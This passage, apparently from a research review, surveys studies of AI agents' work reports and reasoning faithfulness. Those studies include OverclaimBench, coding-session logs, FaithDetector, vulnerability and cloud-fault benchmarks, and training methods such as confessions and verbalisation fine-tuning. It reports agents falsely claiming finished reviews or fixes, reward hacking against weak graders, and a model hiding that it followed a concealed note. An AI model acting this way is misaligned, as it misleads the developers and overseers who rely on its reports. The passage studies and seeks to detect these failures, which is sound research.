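Smyth and colleagues planted 15 defects in the files to test whether agents that falsely claimed full coverage had missed anything important. One was a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Before running any agents, they listed the exact lines needed to identify each defect. They also checked that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and did not report it after they repaired it. In the main runs, agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the listed lines for a defect had reached the model, and almost none otherwise. The 83.2% rate is close to the 80% assumed in the payments calculation.

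Runs that ended in an overclaim missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. The extra misses came mostly from reading less, not from the false claim itself. Runs in which the agent admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of them were proof reviews, where the defects were especially hard to find. But an overclaim gives the reader no reason to look further, because it hides the unfinished work that an honest report would disclose.

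An obvious remedy is for the main agent to divide the reading among other agents, called subagents. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required six Claude and GPT models to use subagents in half the runs and prohibited it in the other half.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
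| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation improved the reviews and made misleading reports less common overall. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent was less likely to say so. One possible reason is that the main agent passes on its subagents' claims without verifying them, a problem that Smyth and colleagues note Anthropic has acknowledged in Opus 5. Another is that the remaining gaps were smaller and easier to overlook.

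### Reports from real coding sessions

The benchmark's tasks are artificial, but developers complain of similar behaviour in their own projects. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of 20,574 coding sessions. A language model extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but episodes of all kinds became less frequent, so the rise does not show that inaccurate reports became more common.

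Anthropic also describes honesty in agentic work as "markedly improved" in Claude Opus 4.8, which was much less likely than earlier models to leave flawed code unreported. On OverclaimBench, the later Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports but still made false claims in most of its incomplete reviews. These findings are compatible, because a model may learn to report flawed code without learning to admit when it hasn't read the code.

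Yang and colleagues studied such reports more closely, starting from the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate reporting. They kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 of the disputed claims, a few of them in more than one category.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
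| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported a fix as part of a code change that had been finalised an hour before the fix existed |

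In one case of overstated success, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to set up the database and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user challenged the claim, the agent found that its setup routine discarded every block of database commands because each began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it described, but its claim about what the edit achieved was false. Checking only whether it had made the edit would have found nothing wrong.

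Many of the disputed reports combined real work with an unsupported conclusion. The agent that reported "Done" had passed 225 tests before it pushed to the wrong place. Fixing such problems took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although the median time was 5.6 minutes.

These 339 claims can't show how often reports are wrong, because they include only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted. To estimate this, Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from separate sessions and compared each with the earlier conversation and tool records. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.24%). A long report with one exaggerated sentence counts the same in this figure as one that is mostly false.

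The 37.24% is only coincidentally close to the 35.9% of all OverclaimBench runs that ended in an explicit overclaim. OverclaimBench checked one kind of claim on tasks designed to be tedious, while Yang and colleagues checked every verifiable claim in ordinary work. Their sample is also biased because it contains only sessions that developers chose to log in public repositories. It excludes company projects, and abandoned sessions may have left no logs.

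### What users notice

Users' complaints are another source of evidence. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) classified failures that users had described in 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. It defined a failure as a departure from how the user expected the agent to carry out a task. The researchers drew up 23 categories of failure, and a language model then found 6,623 instances in the posts and assigned each to a category. Misrepresentation made up 17.3% of the instances, including 10.3% in which an agent misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged.

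These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents misreport their work. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the categories that users had experienced most often bore no relation to those most common on Reddit. Complaints might also undercount false reports, because a user who believes a false report has no reason to post about it. In the survey, users rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice, and they considered misreported actions both serious and hard to notice.

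### Automatic checks

Software might catch false claims that users miss. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to break a report into checkable claims and compare each one with the transcript up to that point, based on their four categories. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims) of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. It detected 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the baseline, and raised fewer false alarms. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when someone pressed a button. Only FaithDetector detected the mismatch. The published error rates imply that about one in five of the 2,356 claims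 in this test was unfaithful.

The comparison doesn't show how much the categories helped, because FaithDetector also used a more structured procedure than the baseline. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. The detector missed 13% of unfaithful claims, which may be the more important number for a developer.

AI judges can do much worse when they have to decide whether a whole task succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested five judge models on customer-service tasks, in which an agent might announce a refund that the database never recorded. Even with the full task specification, no judge exceeded an AUC of 0.65 (guessing would give 0.5). The judges tended to treat confident closing words as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks, though unlike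 the judges, it had learned from labelled examples.

The judges in Advani's test, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are much older than GPT-6 Astra, so FaithDetector's better result may owe a lot to the newer model. The judge in OverclaimBench had an easier task than the others because software had already established which files the agent touched, and the judge only had to decide what the report claimed about them.

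### Reports after a tool fails

Nothing stopped the agents in OverclaimBench from finishing, whereas *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined reports on work that an agent could not do. In each of its 100 tasks, a tool had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. The model received the request and the error before writing its reply, so it had certainly been shown evidence of the failure.

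Six models answered each task twice under three sets of instructions, which produced 3,600 replies. The first set asked only for accurate and helpful answers. The second told the model not to claim anything it had not observed, and to disclose the limitation. The third, called an evidence contract, required four labelled fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. People then scored every reply.

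| Outcome | Ordinary instructions | Told to be transparent | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Gave a useful reply | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

More capable models were not always more honest. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success in 34.0% of its replies, compared with 6.0% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Sonnet's rate fell to 3.0% when the model was told to be transparent, and to zero with the evidence contract.

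These averages combine rates that varied widely with the user's request. In the first three models tested, false claims reached 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, and they were also common when the user asked the agent to hide the failure. They were close to zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent. OverclaimBench's prompts were neutral too, yet most of its incomplete reviews were misleading. This may be because an error message is in plain view, whereas nothing reminds an agent of the files it skipped. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training also rewards the appearance of finished work, though they did not test this.

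There are reasons to be cautious about the evidence contract's success. Every task involved a failed tool, so the experiment can't show whether the contract would make agents doubt work that had succeeded. The tasks were also short and artificial. And the people scoring the replies could see the four fields, so they could guess which instructions the model had received.

Agents' admissions of failure appear more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with the record of their work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.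 The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer with limited time should check claims of success first.

### What the transcript leaves open

A transcript can rule out some reasons for a verdict, such as the contents of a file the agent never opened. It can't confirm the reasons that remain, because it shows what reached the model but not how the model used it.

In an infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 touched 85 of the 100 files and accurately described which parts it had read in full and which it had only searched. It had read the file containing a disabled fraud alarm, but its report never mentioned the defect. It may have overlooked the setting, considered it harmless or dropped it when writing the summary, and neither the transcript nor its honest account of what it read shows which of these happened.

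Smyth and colleagues studied this kind of failure more closely by giving a model a single defective proof to check. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. They suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was on the page. The model did open the file in each of these runs, but no tool call records whether it checked the proof line by line.

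The payments agent could likewise correct its report to say that it opened 25 of the 40 files, and the manager would know to have someone review the other 15. But the report would still leave out the influence of the comment "approved by security", which a reader couldn't detect from the transcript alone. A correct verdict doesn't remove this uncertainty, since an agent can list its actions accurately and reach the right answer for the wrong reason.

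## Do correct technical verdicts rest on the reasons given?

To measure how often a right verdict comes with a wrong reason, researchers need tasks where they can check both. Finding software vulnerabilities is one such task, because the developers' fix shows what was wrong with the code. Diagnosing faults in cloud systems is another, because researchers can cause a fault and then ask an agent to find it.

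### Vulnerabilities blamed on the wrong line

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a C function vulnerable. The defect was in a call to strncpy, which copies text, and could make the program read past the end of a block of memory. The model blamed sprintf instead and praised the use of strncpy as good practice. A developer who followed its report would probably have changed the wrong line. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *Beyond True or False* and measure how common such mismatches are.

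The researchers first needed a record of the true causes, so they had GPT-5 write an account of each of 4,998 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, which covered 149 types. Each account explained how a triggering condition led to the vulnerable operation, with evidence from the official description, the code change that fixed the problem and the developers' discussions. Two of the researchers then worked out the causes of 100 of these vulnerabilities without seeing GPT-5's accounts, and reached the same cause every time. The main test used those 100 and 14 more whose causes people had determined by hand.

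Ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Grok 4, received the code from before and after each fix. They gave a verdict and a root cause, once with the vulnerability type named in the prompt and once without. GPT-5 compared each stated cause with the recorded one, ignoring differences in wording. A reason counted as wrong if it named a different cause, identified the wrong variable or check, left out an essential link or was too general to tie to the code.

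Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong reason. The share was 34.6% when the prompt didn't name the type of vulnerability and 26.1% when it did. These percentages cover both correct reports of vulnerabilities and correct verdicts that repaired code was safe. People checked 400 of GPT-5's comparisons. They disagreed with 9% of those in which GPT-5 judged a reason wrong and 1.5% of those in which it judged a reason right. Adjusting for these disagreements would lower the 30.3% only to about 29%.

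From the same 400 traces, the researchers drew up twelve ways in which the reasoning failed.

| Kind of failure | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Focus | Examining the wrong part of the code |
| Understanding the code | Misreading how data moves, which paths can run, the logic within a function, or how functions interact |
| Logic | Ignoring counter-evidence, mistaking a superficial feature for the cause, starting from a false assumption, or contradicting itself |
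| Text generation | Inventing facts about the code, proposing far-fetched attacks, or adding irrelevant text |

GPT-5 then sorted 2,846 wrong reasons into these categories. Errors in logic and in understanding the code dominated for every model. Invented facts were less common, so "hallucination" is a poor name for most of these errors.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, DAGVUL, trains a model to write its reasoning as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps connected by one-way links that never form a loop. The opening steps may contain only literal facts from the code, such as the size of a block of memory. Each later step must cite the steps it depends on, and every path must end in a conclusion that the code is vulnerable or that a safeguard protects it. The model first learns from 8,157 worked examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards complete graphs and conclusions that match the known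 answer.

The results are scored with a version of F1 that counts a detected vulnerability only if its stated cause is right. On 114 code samples, DAGVUL raised the small model Qwen3-8B from 65.7% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 71.0%. Its average gain over the comparison methods was 13.3%. A second small model reached 78.9% when the prompt named the type of vulnerability, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score of 76.1%. In an exploratory test, however, Codex and Claude Code scored 81.4% and 78.5% without DAGVUL or that hint, because they could look up more of the surrounding code.

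DAGVUL makes the stated cause correct more often, but this doesn't show that the graph produced the verdict. A model could reach the verdict "vulnerable" early and then write a complete graph to support it.

### Checking reasons without knowing the true cause

Nobody has a record of the true cause when an agent reviews new code. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, therefore check a model's reasons against the code itself. In one example, a function frees a block of memory and then tries to read from it, a defect called use-after-free. A model correctly reported this type of defect but put it on the wrong line because it relied on an outdated comment suggesting that a helper function had already released the memory. An AI judge that read the explanation relied on the comment too.

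Their system, VERA, makes the model fill in a structured record with four parts. These list the relevant variables and memory operations, the changes of state along each path (such as from "allocated" to "freed"), the types of vulnerability present, and the verdict. VERA then runs eight checks:

- Five are mechanical. Software checks that the listed variables and operations match the code, that every path mentioned was declared, that no evidence comes from code that can never run, that the steps leave out no declared operation, and that each change of state follows the rules.
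- Two use a language model, which looks for unsupported assumptions and for mistakes about different names for the same memory.
- One uses both methods to check that the verdict agrees with the steps.

In this study, a record is flawed if it contains a contradiction or a claim that the code doesn't support. A flawed record can therefore still name the true cause.

The study's best-known figure is that AI judges missed 87% of the flaws VERA detected. It comes from judges who gave a general assessment of free-form explanations. The models wrote these explanations separately from their structured records, so some may not have contained the flaw VERA found in the record. The paper's case-by-case comparison also implies a lower miss rate, at most 59% to 78% depending on the judge. Judges who received a list of the eight flaw types flagged far too much.

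Hu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by planting known errors in structured records. VERA caught every error in path references and in the order of state changes, but only 53% to 68% of errors in the lists of variables and operations. A judge based on a Mistral model caught nearly all the errors at most stages but raised more false alarms. The judges were all older models, so a current one might do better.

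Flaws were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. The check that the verdict agrees with the steps failed for 64% of correct verdicts and 59% of incorrect ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. But their figures imply that VERA found a flaw in at least 91% of the records. Flaws that common can't distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones, and some may be harmless, such as leaving out a variable that had no bearing on the defect. One would also expect this result if the record had little to do with how the model reached its verdict.

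### Faults diagnosed without the decisive fact

Cloud applications consist of many small services that depend on one another, so a fault in one often appears as an error in another. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents collect the evidence that a diagnosis needs. The researchers caused 754 faults in two test applications, an online shop and a railway ticket service, and saved the output of the diagnostic tools. Agents could query this saved output for up to 20 steps, then had to choose the faulty component and the type of fault from lists. For each fault, the researchers had written down the facts an investigator would have to establish, allowing for different routes to the same conclusion.

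GPT-5 chose both correctly in 68% of cases in each application. In 33.1% of all shop cases and 29.4% of all railway cases, it was right but had not collected all the necessary evidence. These cases made up nearly half of its correct diagnoses in the shop and 43% in the railway service.

In one railway case, an agent saw that a service had failed to connect to its database on port 34001. It correctly diagnosed a wrong port number but never looked up the port the database used, which was 3306. In a shop case, a service's response time rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly blamed an artificial delay in the code, but it never opened the code to find the three-second pause there.

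In the database case, the true port number can't have influenced the agent's verdict, for the same reason that the unopened files couldn't influence the payments agent. Suppose the database had been using port 34001 all along but had crashed, and everything the agent looked at had stayed the same. The agent would have been just as likely to diagnose a wrong port, and it would have been mistaken.

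Wang and colleagues examined 100 correct but incomplete investigations by three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, it had guessed from evidence that fitted several faults, and in the remaining five it had established the cause by a valid route the researchers hadn't listed. Some error messages point strongly to one type of fault, so stopping at one isn't always guesswork, but it leaves unclear which setting to change. The agents in this benchmark gave only a diagnosis, so the study measures missing evidence and not false explanations.

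*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on simulated faults and used GPT-5 to search 3,073 of their reasoning traces for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Anchoring, which means fixing on one hypothesis early and neglecting the others, was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in correct diagnoses. So was an arbitrary choice of evidence. These associations don't show that bad reasoning led to wrong answers, because difficult faults might cause both. Some failures were associated with better results. In one of the agent setups, for example, models that treated imagined tool results as real were more often correct.

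An intervention gives somewhat stronger evidence. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 investigations. In the wrong diagnoses, agents had failed to gather evidence, misread it or overridden it with an early hypothesis. A prototype built to counter these failures raised accuracy in every setup tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Bad reasoning therefore probably causes some of the errors, although the extra checking may also help in other ways.

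The agents in that study had to report how the fault spread from service to service. The researchers compared the links in each report with a path they had worked out themselves. Even among correct diagnoses, no setup averaged an F1 above 0.67 for these links. Replacing Qwen 3.5 Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same setup raised accuracy in finding the source from 79.2% to 90.0%, but raised the F1 for links in correct cases only from 0.66 to 0.67.

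### Four explanations for a wrong reason

These studies count different things as flaws, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

| Study | What counts as a flaw |
|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, on vulnerabilities | The stated cause differs from the true one |
| Hu and colleagues | The code doesn't support a claim, or the record contradicts itself |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent never retrieved a fact needed to confirm the diagnosis |
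| Riddell and colleagues | The trace contains one of 16 listed reasoning failures |
| Lu and colleagues, on cloud faults | The stated path of the fault differs from the true one |

None of these is a measure of fidelity, since a rationale that is wrong about the code can still be faithful to the process behind the verdict. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rightly called the C function vulnerable but blamed sprintf, at least four explanations were possible:

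- It made a lucky guess, and nothing about the defect influenced the verdict.
- It had a sound process but described it badly. The strncpy call led to the verdict, and the explanation named the wrong command.
- It used a shortcut that it didn't mention, such as recognising a published vulnerability from its training data.
- It reasoned badly and reported this faithfully. It flagged the function because of sprintf, and happened to be right because of strncpy.

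For anyone acting on the model's report, it matters whether the process or the description of it was faulty. If the model reasoned badly and described that reasoning accurately, engineers can use its explanation to see what to correct. If its process was sound but it described it badly, its verdicts may be reliable even though developers who follow its explanations will look at the wrong line of code.

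Luck could account for many of the correct verdicts in the vulnerability study. The ten models were right in 2,394 of 4,560 verdicts (52.5%), and random guessing would have scored about 50% because half of the code samples were vulnerable and half were repaired. When the prompt didn't name the type of defect, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%. A model can flag that many vulnerable samples without identifying the defects if it calls nearly every sample vulnerable.

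Models may also rely on shortcuts, such as familiar names and layouts. Lu and colleagues took 100 small test programs and made changes that didn't affect the defect, such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. When the prompt didn't name the type of vulnerability, the models' average score for correct verdicts with correct reasons fell from about 53% to 27%. The score could also have fallen because the inserted code made the logic harder to follow.

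In Hu and colleagues' example with the outdated comment, the model's explanation looks more like a faithful report of bad reasoning, because the mistake follows naturally from believing the comment. But the model could have reached its verdict in some other way and then written the same explanation. To tell which happened, researchers have to find out whether the verdict depends on the reason given.

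### Repairing the cited defect

Suppose an agent calls a function vulnerable because it copies a user's message into a 64-byte block of memory without checking the length. An engineer adds the missing check and changes nothing else. The engineer confirms that the function is now safe by sending it messages that are too long and reviewing the rest of the code, then asks the agent for a new verdict in a fresh conversation.

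The repair also changes the text of the function, and that alone might affect the verdict. So the engineer makes another copy of the original and renames its variables. This copy behaves exactly like the original, so it is still vulnerable.

| Verdict on repaired copy | Verdict on renamed copy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Vulnerable | The verdict depends on the length check, or on something that looks like one |
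| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | The missing check wasn't necessary for the verdict |
| Safe | Safe | Small edits of any kind may change the verdict, so the repair shows little |
| Vulnerable | Safe | The wording mattered and the check didn't, which counts against the stated reason |

The results support the agent's reason only if it calls the repaired copy "safe" and the renamed copy "vulnerable". Even then, the agent may just be reacting to the presence of a check. The engineer can test this by adding a useless check to the original, such as one that confirms the length isn't negative when the variable's type already rules that out. If the agent now says "safe", it is responding to the presence of a check and not to what the check does.

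If the agent calls both copies vulnerable, its explanation for the repaired copy may help show why. If it still cites a missing length check, it has misread the repaired code or is repeating a stock reason. If it names another problem, it may have had two reasons from the start, each sufficient for the verdict, and mentioned only one. It might also call nearly all code vulnerable. In a manual audit of 64 pairs of functions, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol called both the vulnerable and repaired versions vulnerable in 33% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 42%. However, the original developers wrote those repairs, which didn't necessarily fix the defect the model had cited.

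If the agent calls both edited copies safe, it may have recognised the original function from its training data but not the copies. It may also have been nearly undecided about all three. Having the agent review the original function again would show whether its first verdict was stable.

Chance can produce any of these combinations. Suppose an agent calls each version vulnerable in 60% of runs. If it ran once on each copy, it would call the repaired copy safe and the renamed copy vulnerable 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). The engineer should therefore run each version many times and compare the rates.

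Sometimes the function is still vulnerable after the repair. The agent's reason was then wrong or incomplete, even though "vulnerable" is still the correct verdict. The function with strncpy and sprintf is an example, and two separate edits would help to explain it. Fixing the strncpy call makes the function safe, while replacing the sprintf call with a version that checks the length leaves the real defect in place.

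| Explanation for the original verdict | After fixing only strncpy | After changing only sprintf |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | No consistent change | No consistent change |
| Sound process, badly described | Changes to "safe" | Stays "vulnerable" |
| Unmentioned shortcut | Usually stays "vulnerable" | Usually stays "vulnerable" |
| Bad reasoning, faithfully reported | Stays "vulnerable" | Changes to "safe" |

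An agent that relies on a shortcut and one that habitually calls everything vulnerable can give the same results. To tell them apart, the engineer would have to remove suspected cues, such as a comment or a recognisable function name, and test the agent on code known to be safe. If the agent reported only one of two cues, but removing either lowers the rate of "vulnerable" verdicts, it was probably relying on both.

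Lu and colleagues ran parts of this experiment in their vulnerability study. Even the best models both gave the right cause for the vulnerable version and handled the repaired version correctly in fewer than 30% of pairs. But they made their behaviour-preserving edits to a different set of programs, and they didn't repair the defects the models had cited.

The test covers only the reasons an agent gives. If both a missing length check and an alarming comment contribute to a verdict, adding the check can change the verdict without revealing the comment's influence. To test a verdict of "safe", the engineer instead removes a safeguard that the agent cited. The payments agent would do badly on this version, because removing validation from the files it had opened hardly changed its verdicts.

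## Can training and system design narrow the gap?

In the payments review, the comment "approved by security" drove the agent's verdict, but the agent cited the validation code in its report. A developer could reduce this mismatch by changing either the report or the process behind the verdict. A report that cited the comment would warn the manager not to trust the verdict, but the agent would remain easy to fool. Making the verdict depend on the validation code would bring the existing report closer to the truth and also make the agent better at its job.

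### Rewarding traces that help predict the answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, work on the report end. They turn prediction, which Mayne and colleagues used as a test, into a training signal. The method has five steps, and training repeats the last four in each round:

1. The researchers build pairs of inputs. In the main version, one input contains a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the other is the same question without it.
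2. The model answers both questions, writing a trace for the one with the cue.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads that question, trace and answer, and predicts what the first model will answer without the cue. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. The model rewrites each unfaithful trace to state the cue's influence. It tries up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
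5. Training makes the faithful traces more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

The last step minimises a contrastive objective, so called because it sets good examples against bad ones:

loss = −R log p(faithful trace and answer) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(unfaithful trace and answer))

Here p is the probability the model gives to the text. The weight R depends on whether the trace helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

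This objective does not discourage the model from following cues. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. gpt-oss-120b answered "no" both before and after training. Before training, it noted her opinion in its trace but did not give it as a reason. After training, it argued in its trace that the answer should be yes, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

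Hase and Potts score the traces by how well a monitor can use them to detect a cue's influence. The score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers the monitor catches and the share of uninfluenced answers it leaves unflagged. Training raised it by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b on general-knowledge questions. On logic questions, training raised the share of influenced answers the monitor caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Accuracy usually fell by only one or two points. Prompting was much less effective. Describing the test to another model, Qwen3-235B, raised its score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

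The gains were far smaller, about 2 points in the simulator's accuracy, when the paired questions differed in more general ways, for instance by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. On two of the four datasets, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because the traces improved. A manager who wants to know how the payments agent will judge the next service has to make this more general kind of prediction.

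A more open trace also doesn't guarantee a more open final answer. In one physics question, a note marked the wrong option as correct and added "do not show to LLM". After training, the model worked out the right answer in its trace, but decided to follow the note anyway and reminded itself not to show the note. Its final answer revealed neither the note nor the decision to follow it.

An earlier method, verbalisation fine-tuning, teaches a model by imitation to admit when it has followed a cue. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, collected cases in which Llama 3.1 8B had followed a cue without mentioning it. They had Claude edit an admission into the reasoning, then trained Llama on the edited text. The training covered two kinds of cue, but Llama also acknowledged five other kinds more often, with the rate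 rising from 8% to 43%.

They then ran reinforcement learning with a faulty reward that favoured following cues. Acknowledgement rose to 94%, and 6% of responses followed a cue without acknowledging it, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the fine-tuning. Training a model beforehand to ignore cues didn't help, because the faulty reward taught it to follow them again, and 99% of its responses did so without acknowledging them.

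The 94% should be read with caution because, by the end of training, the model followed cues almost every time and said so almost every time. Its admissions therefore no longer distinguished influenced answers from uninfluenced ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of answer, peaked at 77% during training and then fell to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

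Hase and Potts compared their own method with verbalisation fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b. Theirs raised the monitoring score by 27 points, and verbalisation fine-tuning raised it by 5. Their comparison covered fine-tuning alone, whereas Turpin and colleagues saw their highest acknowledgement rates after reinforcement learning.

### Do models learn to name only the tested factors?

A model trained on a fidelity test might learn which factors the test covers and mention those, without becoming better at reporting what influences it. A monitor would then see reassuring scores and miss the influences that the test doesn't cover.

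The results don't fit the simplest version of this objection, which is that models memorise a list of cues. Hase and Potts kept six kinds of cue out of training, and Qwen3-235B's score on these still rose from 35% to 70%. A smaller model trained on general-knowledge questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other sets of questions, including medical exams.

Work on activations supports the same conclusion. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen and Cox (2026) tried to make models acknowledge cues more often by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers (a vector) to a model's activations as it writes. This worked reliably only in the largest of their three models, Gemma 3 12B. There, a vector derived from one kind of cue or dataset also worked on others.

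But nearly all of these cues are text that pushes the model towards an answer. Hase and Potts also tried dissuading cues, such as the label "INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM" beside an option. They trained Qwen3-235B on four of these and tested it on the same four with new questions. Its score rose only from 53% to 57%, although it had fitted its training examples perfectly. Its score on persuading cues rose from 34% to 72%. Hase and Potts compare the small gain on dissuading cues to language models' known trouble with negation. They also saw no transfer between training on cues and training on the more general changes.

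Another experiment put the cue only in the question that the simulator had to predict. The model therefore had to describe how an unseen cue would affect it, and it guessed which cue to discuss. For example, it might write about a comment marking the correct answer when the test question would mention a professor instead. An explanation can be faithful without mentioning a cue that is absent from the question it explains, so the guessing looks like an attempt to anticipate the test.

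The training therefore seems to teach a model to report more than a fixed list of phrases, but much less than everything that influenced its judgement. "Approved by security" resembles the persuading cues, so the training would probably help an agent report its influence. It might do little for a comment such as "not safe to release", which argues against a verdict. The order in which the agent opens the files and a familiar coding style are even less like the cues in these tests.

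### Confessing after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) addresses the incentive to hide things by using a system message to ask the model for a second output, a confession, after it has answered. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, including implied ones, reports whether the answer followed each, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a failure. Ferreira and colleagues instead addressed the same incentive by adding causal information to the reward model's input.

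OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In one test, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had failed to meet the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all responses, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model broke instructions in half of its responses, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations. If it broke them in a tenth, it failed to confess 44%.

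OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, but the confessions became more accurate, even though an equally weak grader scored them. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. The experiment was small-scale. Most of the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as the model not noticing a mistake.

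In a confession, the payments agent could report that it had opened only 25 files when the task called for 40, because the shortfall is in its transcript. It would be less likely to report the comment's influence, since it may have no way of knowing about that influence and may not have broken any instruction.

### Making the verdict follow the reasons

A mismatch between a rationale and behaviour can disappear if either one changes. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, build a general proposal on this, arguing that developers should train models for consistency across related inputs instead of judging each answer alone. Training would maximise

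L + λ × average of φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)

where L is the usual training objective and λ sets how much consistency counts. The function φ is 0 if the outputs y fit together, given the inputs x, and −1 if they don't.

To apply this to a reasoning trace, developers would change the factors the agent cites as decisive and see whether its answer changes accordingly. If the payments agent attributes its answer to validation but still says "safe" after the validation is removed, φ is −1. Training could then correct the stated reason (which Pres and colleagues call self-description) or make the agent act on it (self-alignment). This check can expose an invented cause, but it would miss one that the trace doesn't mention, such as the comment.

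Pres and colleagues argue for this approach but don't test it. They acknowledge that a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming vague or overcautious, so they propose combining consistency with the usual rewards for helpfulness.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* tests a way of making answers depend more on the reasoning trace. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever route led to a rewarded answer, including one that goes directly from the prompt to the answer. One of the paper's methods leaves the model's computation unchanged but stops each update from directly strengthening the attention links between the answer and the prompt, so learning favours routes through the trace. In experiments on small open models, this and related methods made shortcuts more visible in the traces, and in some settings the models also followed fewer wrong hints. One model had trained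 on mathematics without any hints, so it can't have learned to name particular hints.

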